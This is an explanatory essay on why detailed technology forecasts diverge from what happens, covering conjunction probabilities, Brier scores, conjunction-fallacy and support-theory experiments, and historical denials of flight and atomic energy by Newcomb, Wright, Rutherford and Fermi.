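# How Technological Futures Diverge from the Scenarios People Imagine

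## What it means for a predicted future to be wrong

Technology forecasting is the attempt to foresee what people will invent, when, how well it will work and how fast it will spread. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a chapter surveying the field, traces its modern form to a 1945 report for the US Army Air Forces. Most people encounter predictions about technology less formally, in magazine articles, popular books and, lately, essays about artificial intelligence, many of which describe one particular future in detail. These descriptions have a reputation for being wrong, but whether they deserve it depends on what "wrong" means.

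In February 1950, Waldemar Kaempffert, science editor of The New York Times, described in Popular Mechanics how an imaginary family, the Dobsons, would live in 2000. According to *The Future by the Past* (2013), a blog essay on the magazine's predictions, the Dobsons' world had solar cooking, television shopping, food made from sawdust, and rocket planes to soot-free garden cities. A passage reprinted in Afflictor's *Sawdust And Wood Pulp Are Converted Into Sugary Foods* adds an electronic stove in every home, which thaws a half-grilled frozen steak in eight seconds and has it ready two minutes later.

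Kaempffert's scenario of the Dobsons' life in 2000 contains at least six claims, most of which can be divided further. For the Dobsons to live partly on food made from sawdust, chemists had to learn how to make it, factories had to produce it at a price that competed with farming, and shoppers had to be willing to eat it, all before 2000. By that year, only parts of Kaempffert's future had arrived: Americans could shop by television and most of them owned a microwave oven, but they did not travel by rocket or get their sugar from sawdust.

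### Conjunctions and disjunctions

A scenario is a description of the future that combines many particular claims about what happens, when and how. Logically, it is a conjunction, which is true only if all its parts are true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) state in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the probability of A or the probability of B. This is because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens, and the same holds for B.

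Suppose a scenario contains ten claims, each with a 90% probability of being true. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one gives no information about the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such claims, it is about 12%.

But claims in a real scenario are seldom independent. If a single cause decides all ten claims, they are either all true or all false, and the joint probability is the full 90%. If exactly one of the ten must be false, and each is equally likely to be that one, each claim still has a 90% chance of being true, but the joint probability is zero. In general, the joint probability is the probability of the first claim, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. Television shopping and electronic stoves both depend on cheap electronics,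 so a world with one is more likely to have the other, while rocket planes are largely independent of both.

By contrast, the expected number of true claims is nine out of ten in all three cases, because it does not depend on how the claims are linked. A reader who rejects a scenario at the first false detail may be rejecting a description that is nine-tenths right.

A disjunction is a claim that is true if at least one of its parts is true, and so it is never less probable than its most probable part. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, quotes a remark about why lawyers avoid disjunctions in their closing speeches. A prosecutor who argued that the defendant killed to hide an embezzlement, or else from jealousy, or else over a blocked promotion would sound unsure of the case, although each added motive can only make guilt more probable. (Psychologists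 have run experiments on how people judge such combinations.)

If five routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how the routes are related. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which leaves about 67% for at least one success. If the same circumstances open or close all five, the chance is only 20%. If no two can succeed together, the chances add up to 100%. A list of five routes therefore proves little until its author shows how much they depend on each other. For example, five routes that all assume very cheap energy will all fail if energy stays expensive.

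### Three meanings of "systematically wrong"

People who call detailed predictions systematically wrong may mean that a detailed scenario almost never comes true exactly. This is correct, because each uncertain claim added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. Even a perfect forecaster who correctly gives 90% to each of ten independent claims should expect at least one to fail about two times in three. We don't need a history of failed scenarios to establish this, and such a history counts against a forecaster only if they expected the whole scenario to come true.

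They may instead mean that forecasters are overconfident, with claims that come true less often than their stated probabilities imply. This is a criticism of the forecaster's judgement, and proving it requires knowing those probabilities. Kaempffert's sawdust prediction looks foolish if he was sure of it, but quite reasonable if he gave it a one-in-five chance.

People who call predictions wrong may also mean that the errors lean one way, for instance that inventions arrive later than forecast or turn out less grand. Checking for this requires only the predicted and actual dates and sizes. If a forecaster dates ten inventions to within five years, but is twenty years too early on five and twenty years too late on the rest, the forecaster is badly overconfident, but the errors don't lean either way. If all ten inventions had come twenty years late, readers would have known which way to correct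 the next forecast.

Historical cases can test whether predictions are overconfident and whether they lean in one direction, but both tests are limited because a list of predictions contains only what somebody thought to predict. John Lienhard, of the University of Houston, observed that Xerox machines were just about to reach the market when Kaempffert's article appeared. He concluded that any prediction is an extrapolation and cannot allow for invention. That is too sweeping, since the article is full of inventions, some of which came. But an item-by-item check of the Dobsons' household will count the rocket plane that never arrived and miss whatever Kaempffert left out. A predicted future can therefore seem too ambitious even if it underestimated change in some areas.

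### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability come true, and likewise for other probabilities. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) applied this test to the staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose investigators attach probabilities to predictions about their grants. Across 743 scored predictions, the staff were reasonably well calibrated except at the top of the scale, where events they rated at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. This suggests overconfidence, but the top group contained only eight predictions. Staff also usually scored their own predictions.

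Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If half of all stocks rise in a month, a person who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but, as Prieto points out, will make no money from it. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, therefore also rewards distinguishing events that will happen from those that will not. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

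Kaempffert stated no probabilities, but suppose that a reader of his in 1950 had written down three:

| Claim about the year 2000 | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most American homes have an electronic oven | 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Suburban families travel by rocket plane | 70% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Families get much of their sugar from sawdust | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, so the score, their average, is 0.18. That is somewhat better than the 0.25 the reader would have scored by saying 50% all three times. Nearly all of the loss comes from the rocket plane. If the reader had been certain of it, its squared gap would have been 1 and the score 0.35, worse than saying 50% each time.

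Squaring the gap also removes any reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) to give weather forecasters no motive to announce anything other than what they believed. His original version added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores in older work can be twice what the modern formula gives.

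*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), a test of AI systems on questions about recent events, reports calibration separately from the Brier score because a good Brier score can conceal overconfidence. Someone who is certain that ten things will happen, and is right about nine, scores 0.10. That is a very good score, but anyone who staked everything on the one that didn't happen has lost everything.

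### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Few historical predictions come in a form that permits any of this. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them.

The first obstacle to judging a prediction is its wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 is harder, because, as Muehlhauser notes, it comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even the Dobsons' diet is open to dispute, since food manufacturers do add cellulose from wood pulp to grated cheese. The score also depends on how predictions are counted. Rose (2007), in *The next (last)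 100 Years*, reprints some of the 29 predictions that John Watkins published in the Ladies' Home Journal in 1900. In one, Watkins predicted that air-ships would serve as warships and carry scientists aloft but would never compete with surface cars and ships for passengers. This is wrong if counted as a single prediction, but two of its three parts are right if they are counted separately.

Many predictions lack a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on a collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which only 95 gave a timeline for AI's development. Even when a prediction has a date, graders must decide how late it can come true and still count as correct. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade a 1999 book's forecasts for 2009, a forecast passed if it was true by 2011. That seems fair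 for a round ten-year horizon, but a stricter rule could have lowered the book's score.

People remember predictions selectively. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people edit their recollections until they seem to have been right all along, so only the prediction as written at the time should count. Muehlhauser describes how writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly, but neither list is a representative sample of old forecasts.

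Finally, a score means little without a baseline, the score that somebody with no special skill would have got. In a series of ten forecasts in Brier's paper, it rained three times, so a forecaster who knew only that frequency could have said 30% every day and scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts scored roughly 0.10. Weather records supply that kind of baseline, but there is no comparable record for rocket planes. Without one, a long run of correct predictions may show only that the forecaster picked easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years.

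### Conditional predictions and denials

Some predictions can't be scored because they were never plain statements about what will happen. Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions about AI into four types. Timeline and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that people take for human) by 2000. Plans are claims that a certain project would succeed if carried out, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. Issues and metastatements concern obstacles or the field as a whole, including claims that AI is impossible. They treat the fourth type, scenarios, as conditional predictions that certain outcomes will follow if certain conditions hold. Their example is that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run.

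Reading a scenario as a conditional claim changes what counts as failure. Suppose the conditions have a 30% chance of arising, and the outcome would then follow with 90% probability. The 90% estimate may be defensible, but the future the scenario depicts has a probability of only 27%. If the conditions never arise, the conditional claim is untested and so has not failed. Kaempffert left himself this kind of excuse when he wrote that the only obstacles to accurate prophecy were vested interests, which might retard progress. Unless someone can check whether vested interests did intervene, a defender can blame them for any predicted technology that never appeared, such as the rocket plane.

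Scenario writers can also defend a wrong scenario by saying they never meant it as a prediction. The National Academies' chapter describes scenarios as stories about alternative futures and credits the strategist Herman Kahn with pioneering their use in thinking through nuclear deterrence. It counts a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, and treats accuracy as desirable but not required. This standard is reasonable for a planner who compares several futures, but it does little to excuse a writer who presents one future and expects readers to believe it. The chapter also acknowledges that people can only tell in retrospect whether a decision was good.

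A claim that something will not happen is also a prediction. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the law of conservation of energy implies a very broad one, that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Confidence in that prediction comes from well-tested physics. An antiprediction is a confident statement that sounds startling but is close to what someone with almost no information should believe. It usually states that one salient possibility will not occur. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who put his odds of winning a new Australian lottery at fifty-fifty, since he would either win or not. The antiprediction is "you won't win", which is safe because only one of millions of combinations wins.

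## Experiments on what imagining a scenario does to judgement

People tend to judge a scenario by how well it fits what they know, and rarely by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. An added detail can improve the fit while making the scenario less probable. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how much this distorts people's estimates.

### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few high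 answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

No individual forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one of the two questions. The two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but the result does not show which group was wrong. The mention of an invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have overlooked invasion as a way for relations to collapse. Scoring the forecasts would not settle this, because neither event happened in 1983 and both averages would have a Brier score below 0.0001.

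A second pair of questions suggests that oversight was part of the cause. The average estimated probability was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same drop combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller than in the first pair because a fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind.

In other experiments, the same person judged both descriptions. The best known concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who is single, outspoken and bright. As a student, she studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% said that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts when comparing them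 directly. They attribute it to the representativeness heuristic, or judging probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule that a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

Most doctors committed the conjunction fallacy despite their medical knowledge. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. On this and similar problems, an average of 91% ranked a typical symptom combined with a very unusual one as more likely than the unusual one alone. Training in statistics helped more, though among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still committed the fallacy in a version of the Linda problem that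 made the comparison obvious.

The experiments most relevant to scenarios are those in which one detail helps to explain another. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". The figure fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, so the link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error. Scenario writers create many such links when they give each event a plausible cause.

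These percentages do not show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, because the problems were designed to produce it. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that detail can be useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to be right. A reader can sensibly prefer the more informative forecast, as long as they don't think it more probable.

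### The dispute over wording and frequencies

Tversky and Kahneman found that a small change of wording could prevent many of the errors. When they asked what percentage of the surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% when respondents also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

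The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer drew on such results in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), where he argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory and that people reason much better when a problem is about frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that frequencies help mainly when the same person sees both descriptions, because frequencies then make it clear that one group contains the other. When they gave the descriptions to different people, the error persisted even with frequencies.

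Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, attributed the effect to the ambiguity of "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" normally means everyone who is either a friend or a colleague, so "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists. Hertwig asked students in Munich how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description, with 30 students judging each description. Their average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording.

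Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, report three experiments in which different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he thought people would not misread, and predicted that it would remove the effect. Kahneman predicted that it would not. The experiments also differed in how many unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, each student had to estimate. The average estimates were:

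| Category | One unrelated category | No unrelated categories | Five unrelated categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Conjunction with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Conjunction with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held when students also estimated other categories, and Hertwig's held when they did not. Neither had expected this pattern. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one factor, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions override the representativeness heuristic. They agreed that an unrelated category encourages the error by leading people to make comparisons. Hertwig pointed out that the five extra categories lowered the estimate for bank tellers but left the "and are" estimate almost unchanged. The effect returned because bank tellers had come to seem rarer.

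The effect also depended on the story. The students read about a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or Republicans and artists. In the first experiment, this story produced no conjunction effect with any wording. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 participants in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, so the critics were right that it is less general than the Linda problem suggests. But the results did not support the theory that the effect comes from misreading the ambiguous word "and".

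Frequencies are also harder to use in forecasting than in a health survey. A survey contains 100 actual men, but a forecaster judging how likely war is in a particular year has only that year and must imagine the other 99.

### Imagining a single outcome

Imagining a scenario may be enough to make it seem more probable. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. The exercise gave them no information about the election, so better evidence can't explain the difference.

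Carroll also had 93 undergraduates imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ.

Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and thought this was because people construct causes for it. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, but explaining it made no further difference. He attributed the result to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when it comes to mind easily. This explanation is compatible with the heart-attack experiment if a cause matters mainly because it makes the effect easier to picture.

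*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) reports a similar effect in mock jurors who read about murder cases in which the defendant claimed that his DNA matched the evidence by coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Published scenarios usually contain evidence and arguments as well as images, so a reader may have good reason to become more confident after reading one. But Carroll's election experiment implies that some of the increase in confidence could have occurred without the arguments.

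### What people miss when possibilities are left out

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail, grouping related causes into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

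Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches were as common as before, so these participants should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems". Garage mechanics raised that category by only about half as much as they should have, and students by even less. Participants also treated a set of causes as more important when the researchers split it into two branches.

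One explanation is availability, since causes that nobody mentions are harder to bring to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested it against two others. Participants may find the branches ambiguous and place a missing cause under one that remains, or they may trust the tree and assume it includes every important cause. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is dangerous for a reader of forecasts, because an expert can leave out a future simply because it never occurred to them.

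A single scenario resembles a fault tree with one branch, with every future the scenario leaves out grouped under "all other". The experiment suggests that readers will underestimate the probability of those other futures.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory that covers most of these results. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, hold that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

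P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. The central assumption is that a general description usually has less support than a list of its parts. "An accident" brings less to mind than "a traffic accident, a drowning, an electrocution or any other accident", although both cover the same events. Dividing a description into parts this way is called unpacking.

Suppose a peace conference can end in a treaty, a walkout or a postponement. Each outcome has a support of 3 when somebody names it, but any two of them together have a support of only 4 when described as "anything else". A person who judges each outcome in turn against "anything else" will give it a chance of 3/7, or about 43%, so the three chances will add up to about 129%.

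Unpacking can move the estimate in either direction:

- If someone divides the treaty into "a treaty that everyone signs" and "a treaty that only some sign", with a support of 2 each, its judged probability rises to 4/8, or 50%.
- If someone instead spells out "anything else" as a walkout or a postponement, the alternatives have a support of 6 and the treaty falls to 3/9, or 33%.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects. When people judged two possibilities, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should, but with three or more the total was higher. The excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies, which fits Gigerenzer's observation that people do better with counts.

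The fault-tree results follow directly from the theory, because removing a branch moves its causes into "all other problems", where they have less support. Carroll's results fit if imagining an outcome adds to its support. For the Istanbul forecasters, the theory allows "invasion and suspension" to have more support than "suspension" alone but does not require it, so representativeness or the causal link is still needed to explain why adding the invasion had such an effect.

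### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Many consultants recommend working through scenarios as a cure for narrow thinking. The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested whether it improves experts' judgement. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises on the futures of Japan and of Canada, where Quebec might secede. Experts gave probabilities to a few broad outcomes, then considered more specific ways each might come about.

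The exercises made experts take more possibilities seriously, but they also led experts to raise the probabilities of some outcomes without lowering the others enough to compensate. The totals for mutually exclusive outcomes rose above 1, which means at least one probability in each of those totals must be too high. This is stronger evidence of error than the Istanbul result, where two groups disagreed and the higher estimate may have been the better one.

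Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt them. The foxes had been the better forecasters in his main study, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability estimates more than the hedgehogs'. Foxes raised their estimates because they could see how almost any scenario might happen, while hedgehogs more often dismissed scenarios that conflicted with their main idea.

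### Reading one scenario and reading several

A reader of one vivid scenario, much like the second group of forecasters in Istanbul, sees the detailed version with no plain version to compare it with. The reader can get that comparison by estimating the probability of the outcome before reading the story. If they then give the full story a higher probability than they gave the outcome alone, one of the two estimates has to change. The first estimate may have been too low because the reader had overlooked a route that the story revealed.

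Tversky and Kahneman warn that imagining a plan step by step biases people towards expecting it to succeed, so scenarios about large projects need particular care. A plan's success follows from a series of likely steps, which a writer can narrate as a single story. The plan can also fail in many ways that are each unlikely, and covering them would take dozens of stories.

Reading several scenarios helps with neglected possibilities but brings the problem that Tetlock found. The remedy depends on how the scenarios are related. If they are different routes to the same outcome, their number should raise the reader's estimate of that outcome, though support theory predicts that a long list will also raise it when the routes add nothing new. (Some writers on AI risk argue that splitting an argument into successive stages misleads in the opposite direction, by making its conclusion look too improbable.)

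If the scenarios exclude one another, the reader can check that their probabilities add up to no more than 100%. Someone who gives three such futures 50%, 40% and 30% has a total of 120%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 reduces them to about 42%, 33% and 25%, but this assumes that one of the three will happen. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance of some other future, the three scenarios share the remaining 80%, which reduces them to about 33%, 27% and 20%.

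## Predictions and denials before 1945: the American record, flight and atomic energy

### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

The historian George Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true.

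A success rate below half shows overconfidence only if the forecasters expected to do better, and Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters seldom state how sure they are.

Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to the accuracy of predictions, and that expertise in the particular field was unrelated to it. On this evidence, an electrical engineer's forecast about electric power deserved no more trust than a chemist's. However, experts may have attempted harder predictions, which would hide some of their advantage.

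Predictions that things would stay the same did not come true significantly more or less often than predictions of change. This is surprising, since most things stay the same from one year to the next. A likely reason is that people seldom predict no change unless somebody else expects a change, as when several scientists around 1900 said that people would not fly.

Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A predicted effect often depends both on the technology arriving and on people using it as the forecaster expected.

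Muehlhauser formed a similar impression from reading old forecasts. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he writes that futurists were fairly good at judging which technologies would be feasible, but often expected them too soon and had little ability to predict their social consequences. He also thought that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible. Wise's comparison offers little support for that last impression, because predictions of change failed about as often as predictions of continuity.

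Success rates differ in other collections of predictions. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Perfection* (2007), about 80% of the predictions that the novelist H. G. Wells published in 1901 were at least partly right. Wells is famous partly because he predicted well, so his record may not be typical.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts from reports published between 1964 and 2000. A ten-year forecast counted as successful if the event happened within three years of the predicted date, and longer forecasts had proportionally more leeway. The forecasts beat uninformed guesses, and those based on trends beat those based on expert opinion. Events were as likely to happen before the predicted date as after it. But Muehlhauser's organisation had chosen the reports partly for their analytical rigour, so the forecasts were probably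 better than the average magazine prediction.

### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

The philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the dangers of AI, have used denials from before 1945 to argue that people should not rely on experts who call a technology impossible or remote. Michael Aird argued in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) that these examples are weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest. The dispute depends partly on what the deniers actually said.

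Simon Newcomb, a prominent American astronomer, is often cited as an example of a failed prediction. *Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people* quotes him as declaring in 1902 that heavier-than-air flight was "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". The list gives no source, and the sentence does not appear in Newcomb's September 1901 article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, published a little over two years before the Wright brothers flew.

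In that article, Newcomb declined to answer his own question with a yes or a no. He expected critics to remind him of earlier philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. He then argued from scaling that small machines have the advantage. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must support twice the weight. Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

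The scaling law is correct, but it does not by itself determine how large a flying machine can be. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the doubled machine can still fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). If its shape is unchanged, air resistance rises in proportion to weight, so the power it needs rises about elevenfold (8 × 1.4). Newcomb calculated that the larger engine would deliver less than eight times the power. The size limit therefore depends on the engine's power-to-weight ratio, for which Newcomb gave no figure. The Wrights flew with a light petrol engine and wings of wood and cloth.

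In October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight, Newcomb wrote in the magazine *The Independent* that the twentieth century would quite likely find natural forces that let people fly between continents (reprinted by Today in Science History). He denied that people could fly with existing means. In his 1906 book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he called the proof of this as complete as the proof of any physical fact could be. He said flight would need either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and a new force to exploit it, or a way of reversing gravity.

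This more careful denial was also wrong. The Wrights combined existing materials with a better understanding of wings and control, which was the sort of ingenious contrivance that Newcomb had dismissed. In October 1905, Wilbur Wright flew about 24 miles in a single flight. Newcomb reprinted his claim in *Side-lights on Astronomy* after the Wrights had disproved it, though few people knew of their progress, and he acknowledged in the preface that he had taken most of the chapter from his 1903 article.

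Newcomb's predictions about the use of aircraft were mixed. He thought that a traveller with wings would hardly get from Boston to New York faster than by train, and that a flying machine could carry only its owner even if somebody discovered the new metal. He also expected any engine failure to be fatal, although people were already flying gliders. He was more hopeful about airships at least 200 feet wide and four or five times as long, but doubted that they could compete with steamships. In the 1930s, German airships of roughly that length carried passengers across the Atlantic but never replaced ships.

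### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Ord and Yudkowsky both note that Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. The evidence is a speech Wright gave in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled telling his brother Orville so.

Aird suggests that Wright may have invented or embellished the story to make the achievement sound more remarkable, or that he made the original remark in frustration. Aird has no direct evidence for any of these explanations, as one of his readers objected. But Wright's recollection of a private conversation seven years earlier is weak evidence of what he sincerely expected. In May 1900, Wright told the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. He may have changed his mind about when people would fly after disappointing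 glider trials in 1901, but he kept building aircraft.

The speech is also unreliable where Wright says that the mistake made him avoid all predictions since. In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by a prediction that rivals would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also mocked three aviation enthusiasts in France who had predicted two years earlier that somebody there would surpass the Wrights within three months.

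Less than two weeks after that letter, Henri Farman won a French prize for the first circular flight of more than a kilometre, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909. The enthusiasts' predictions had been too early. Wright was probably too pessimistic, though the French had arguably learned too much from him for their solution to count as independent.

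### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". Physicists then transmuted atoms by firing particles at them. Most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right that this was a hopeless way to generate power.

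Ord writes that Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, discovered the idea of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. The historian Richard Rhodes also dates the idea to 12 September. In a footnote that Aird quotes, Ord acknowledges some debate about the exact timing and about how much of the problem Szilard had solved.

Szilard's idea was to let the reaction supply its own particles. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus easily. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could trigger further reactions. Everything depends on k, the average number of new reactions that each reaction causes:

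- If k is 0.9, the reaction dies out. A single starting reaction leads to about ten in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.
- If k is 1.1, the reaction grows. After 100 generations, a single starting reaction has become about 14,000 reactions per generation.

Szilard did not know of an element that would work. Nuclear fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, was unknown until the end of 1938. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* therefore wrongly describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from fission. Rutherford had dismissed the broader hope of getting energy from atoms, and his reasons applied to the methods of 1933. Ord also mentions a suggestion that Rutherford privately foresaw a weapon and wanted to discourage interest in it. If so, his remark does not reveal what he expected.

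Enrico Fermi's doubts came later, when physicists knew about fission. In 1939, he told Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. In December 1942, Fermi directed the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago.

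Fermi's 10% forecast has a Brier score of 0.81 for this event, close to the worst possible score of 1. But this may have been the one time in ten when such an event happens. Judging Fermi's calibration would require many more of his forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky says he did not keep the citation, so this second denial is weak evidence.

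### What the denials prove

Ord concludes from these cases that a confident dismissal by eminent scientists is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but that their record is too poor for anyone to "bet our lives" on such a dismissal. Yudkowsky goes further, writing that key developments "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. His explanation is that experts call something distant when they cannot see how to do it, and that not knowing how feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two.

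How far a denial should change somebody's mind depends on how often experts make such denials in each situation. Suppose a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and that experts dismiss 90% of breakthroughs that are further away than that. The effect of a dismissal then depends on how often they also dismiss the ones that are close:

| Share of imminent breakthroughs that experts dismiss | Chance of a breakthrough within five years, after a dismissal |
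|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | about 7% |
| 5% | about 0.6% |

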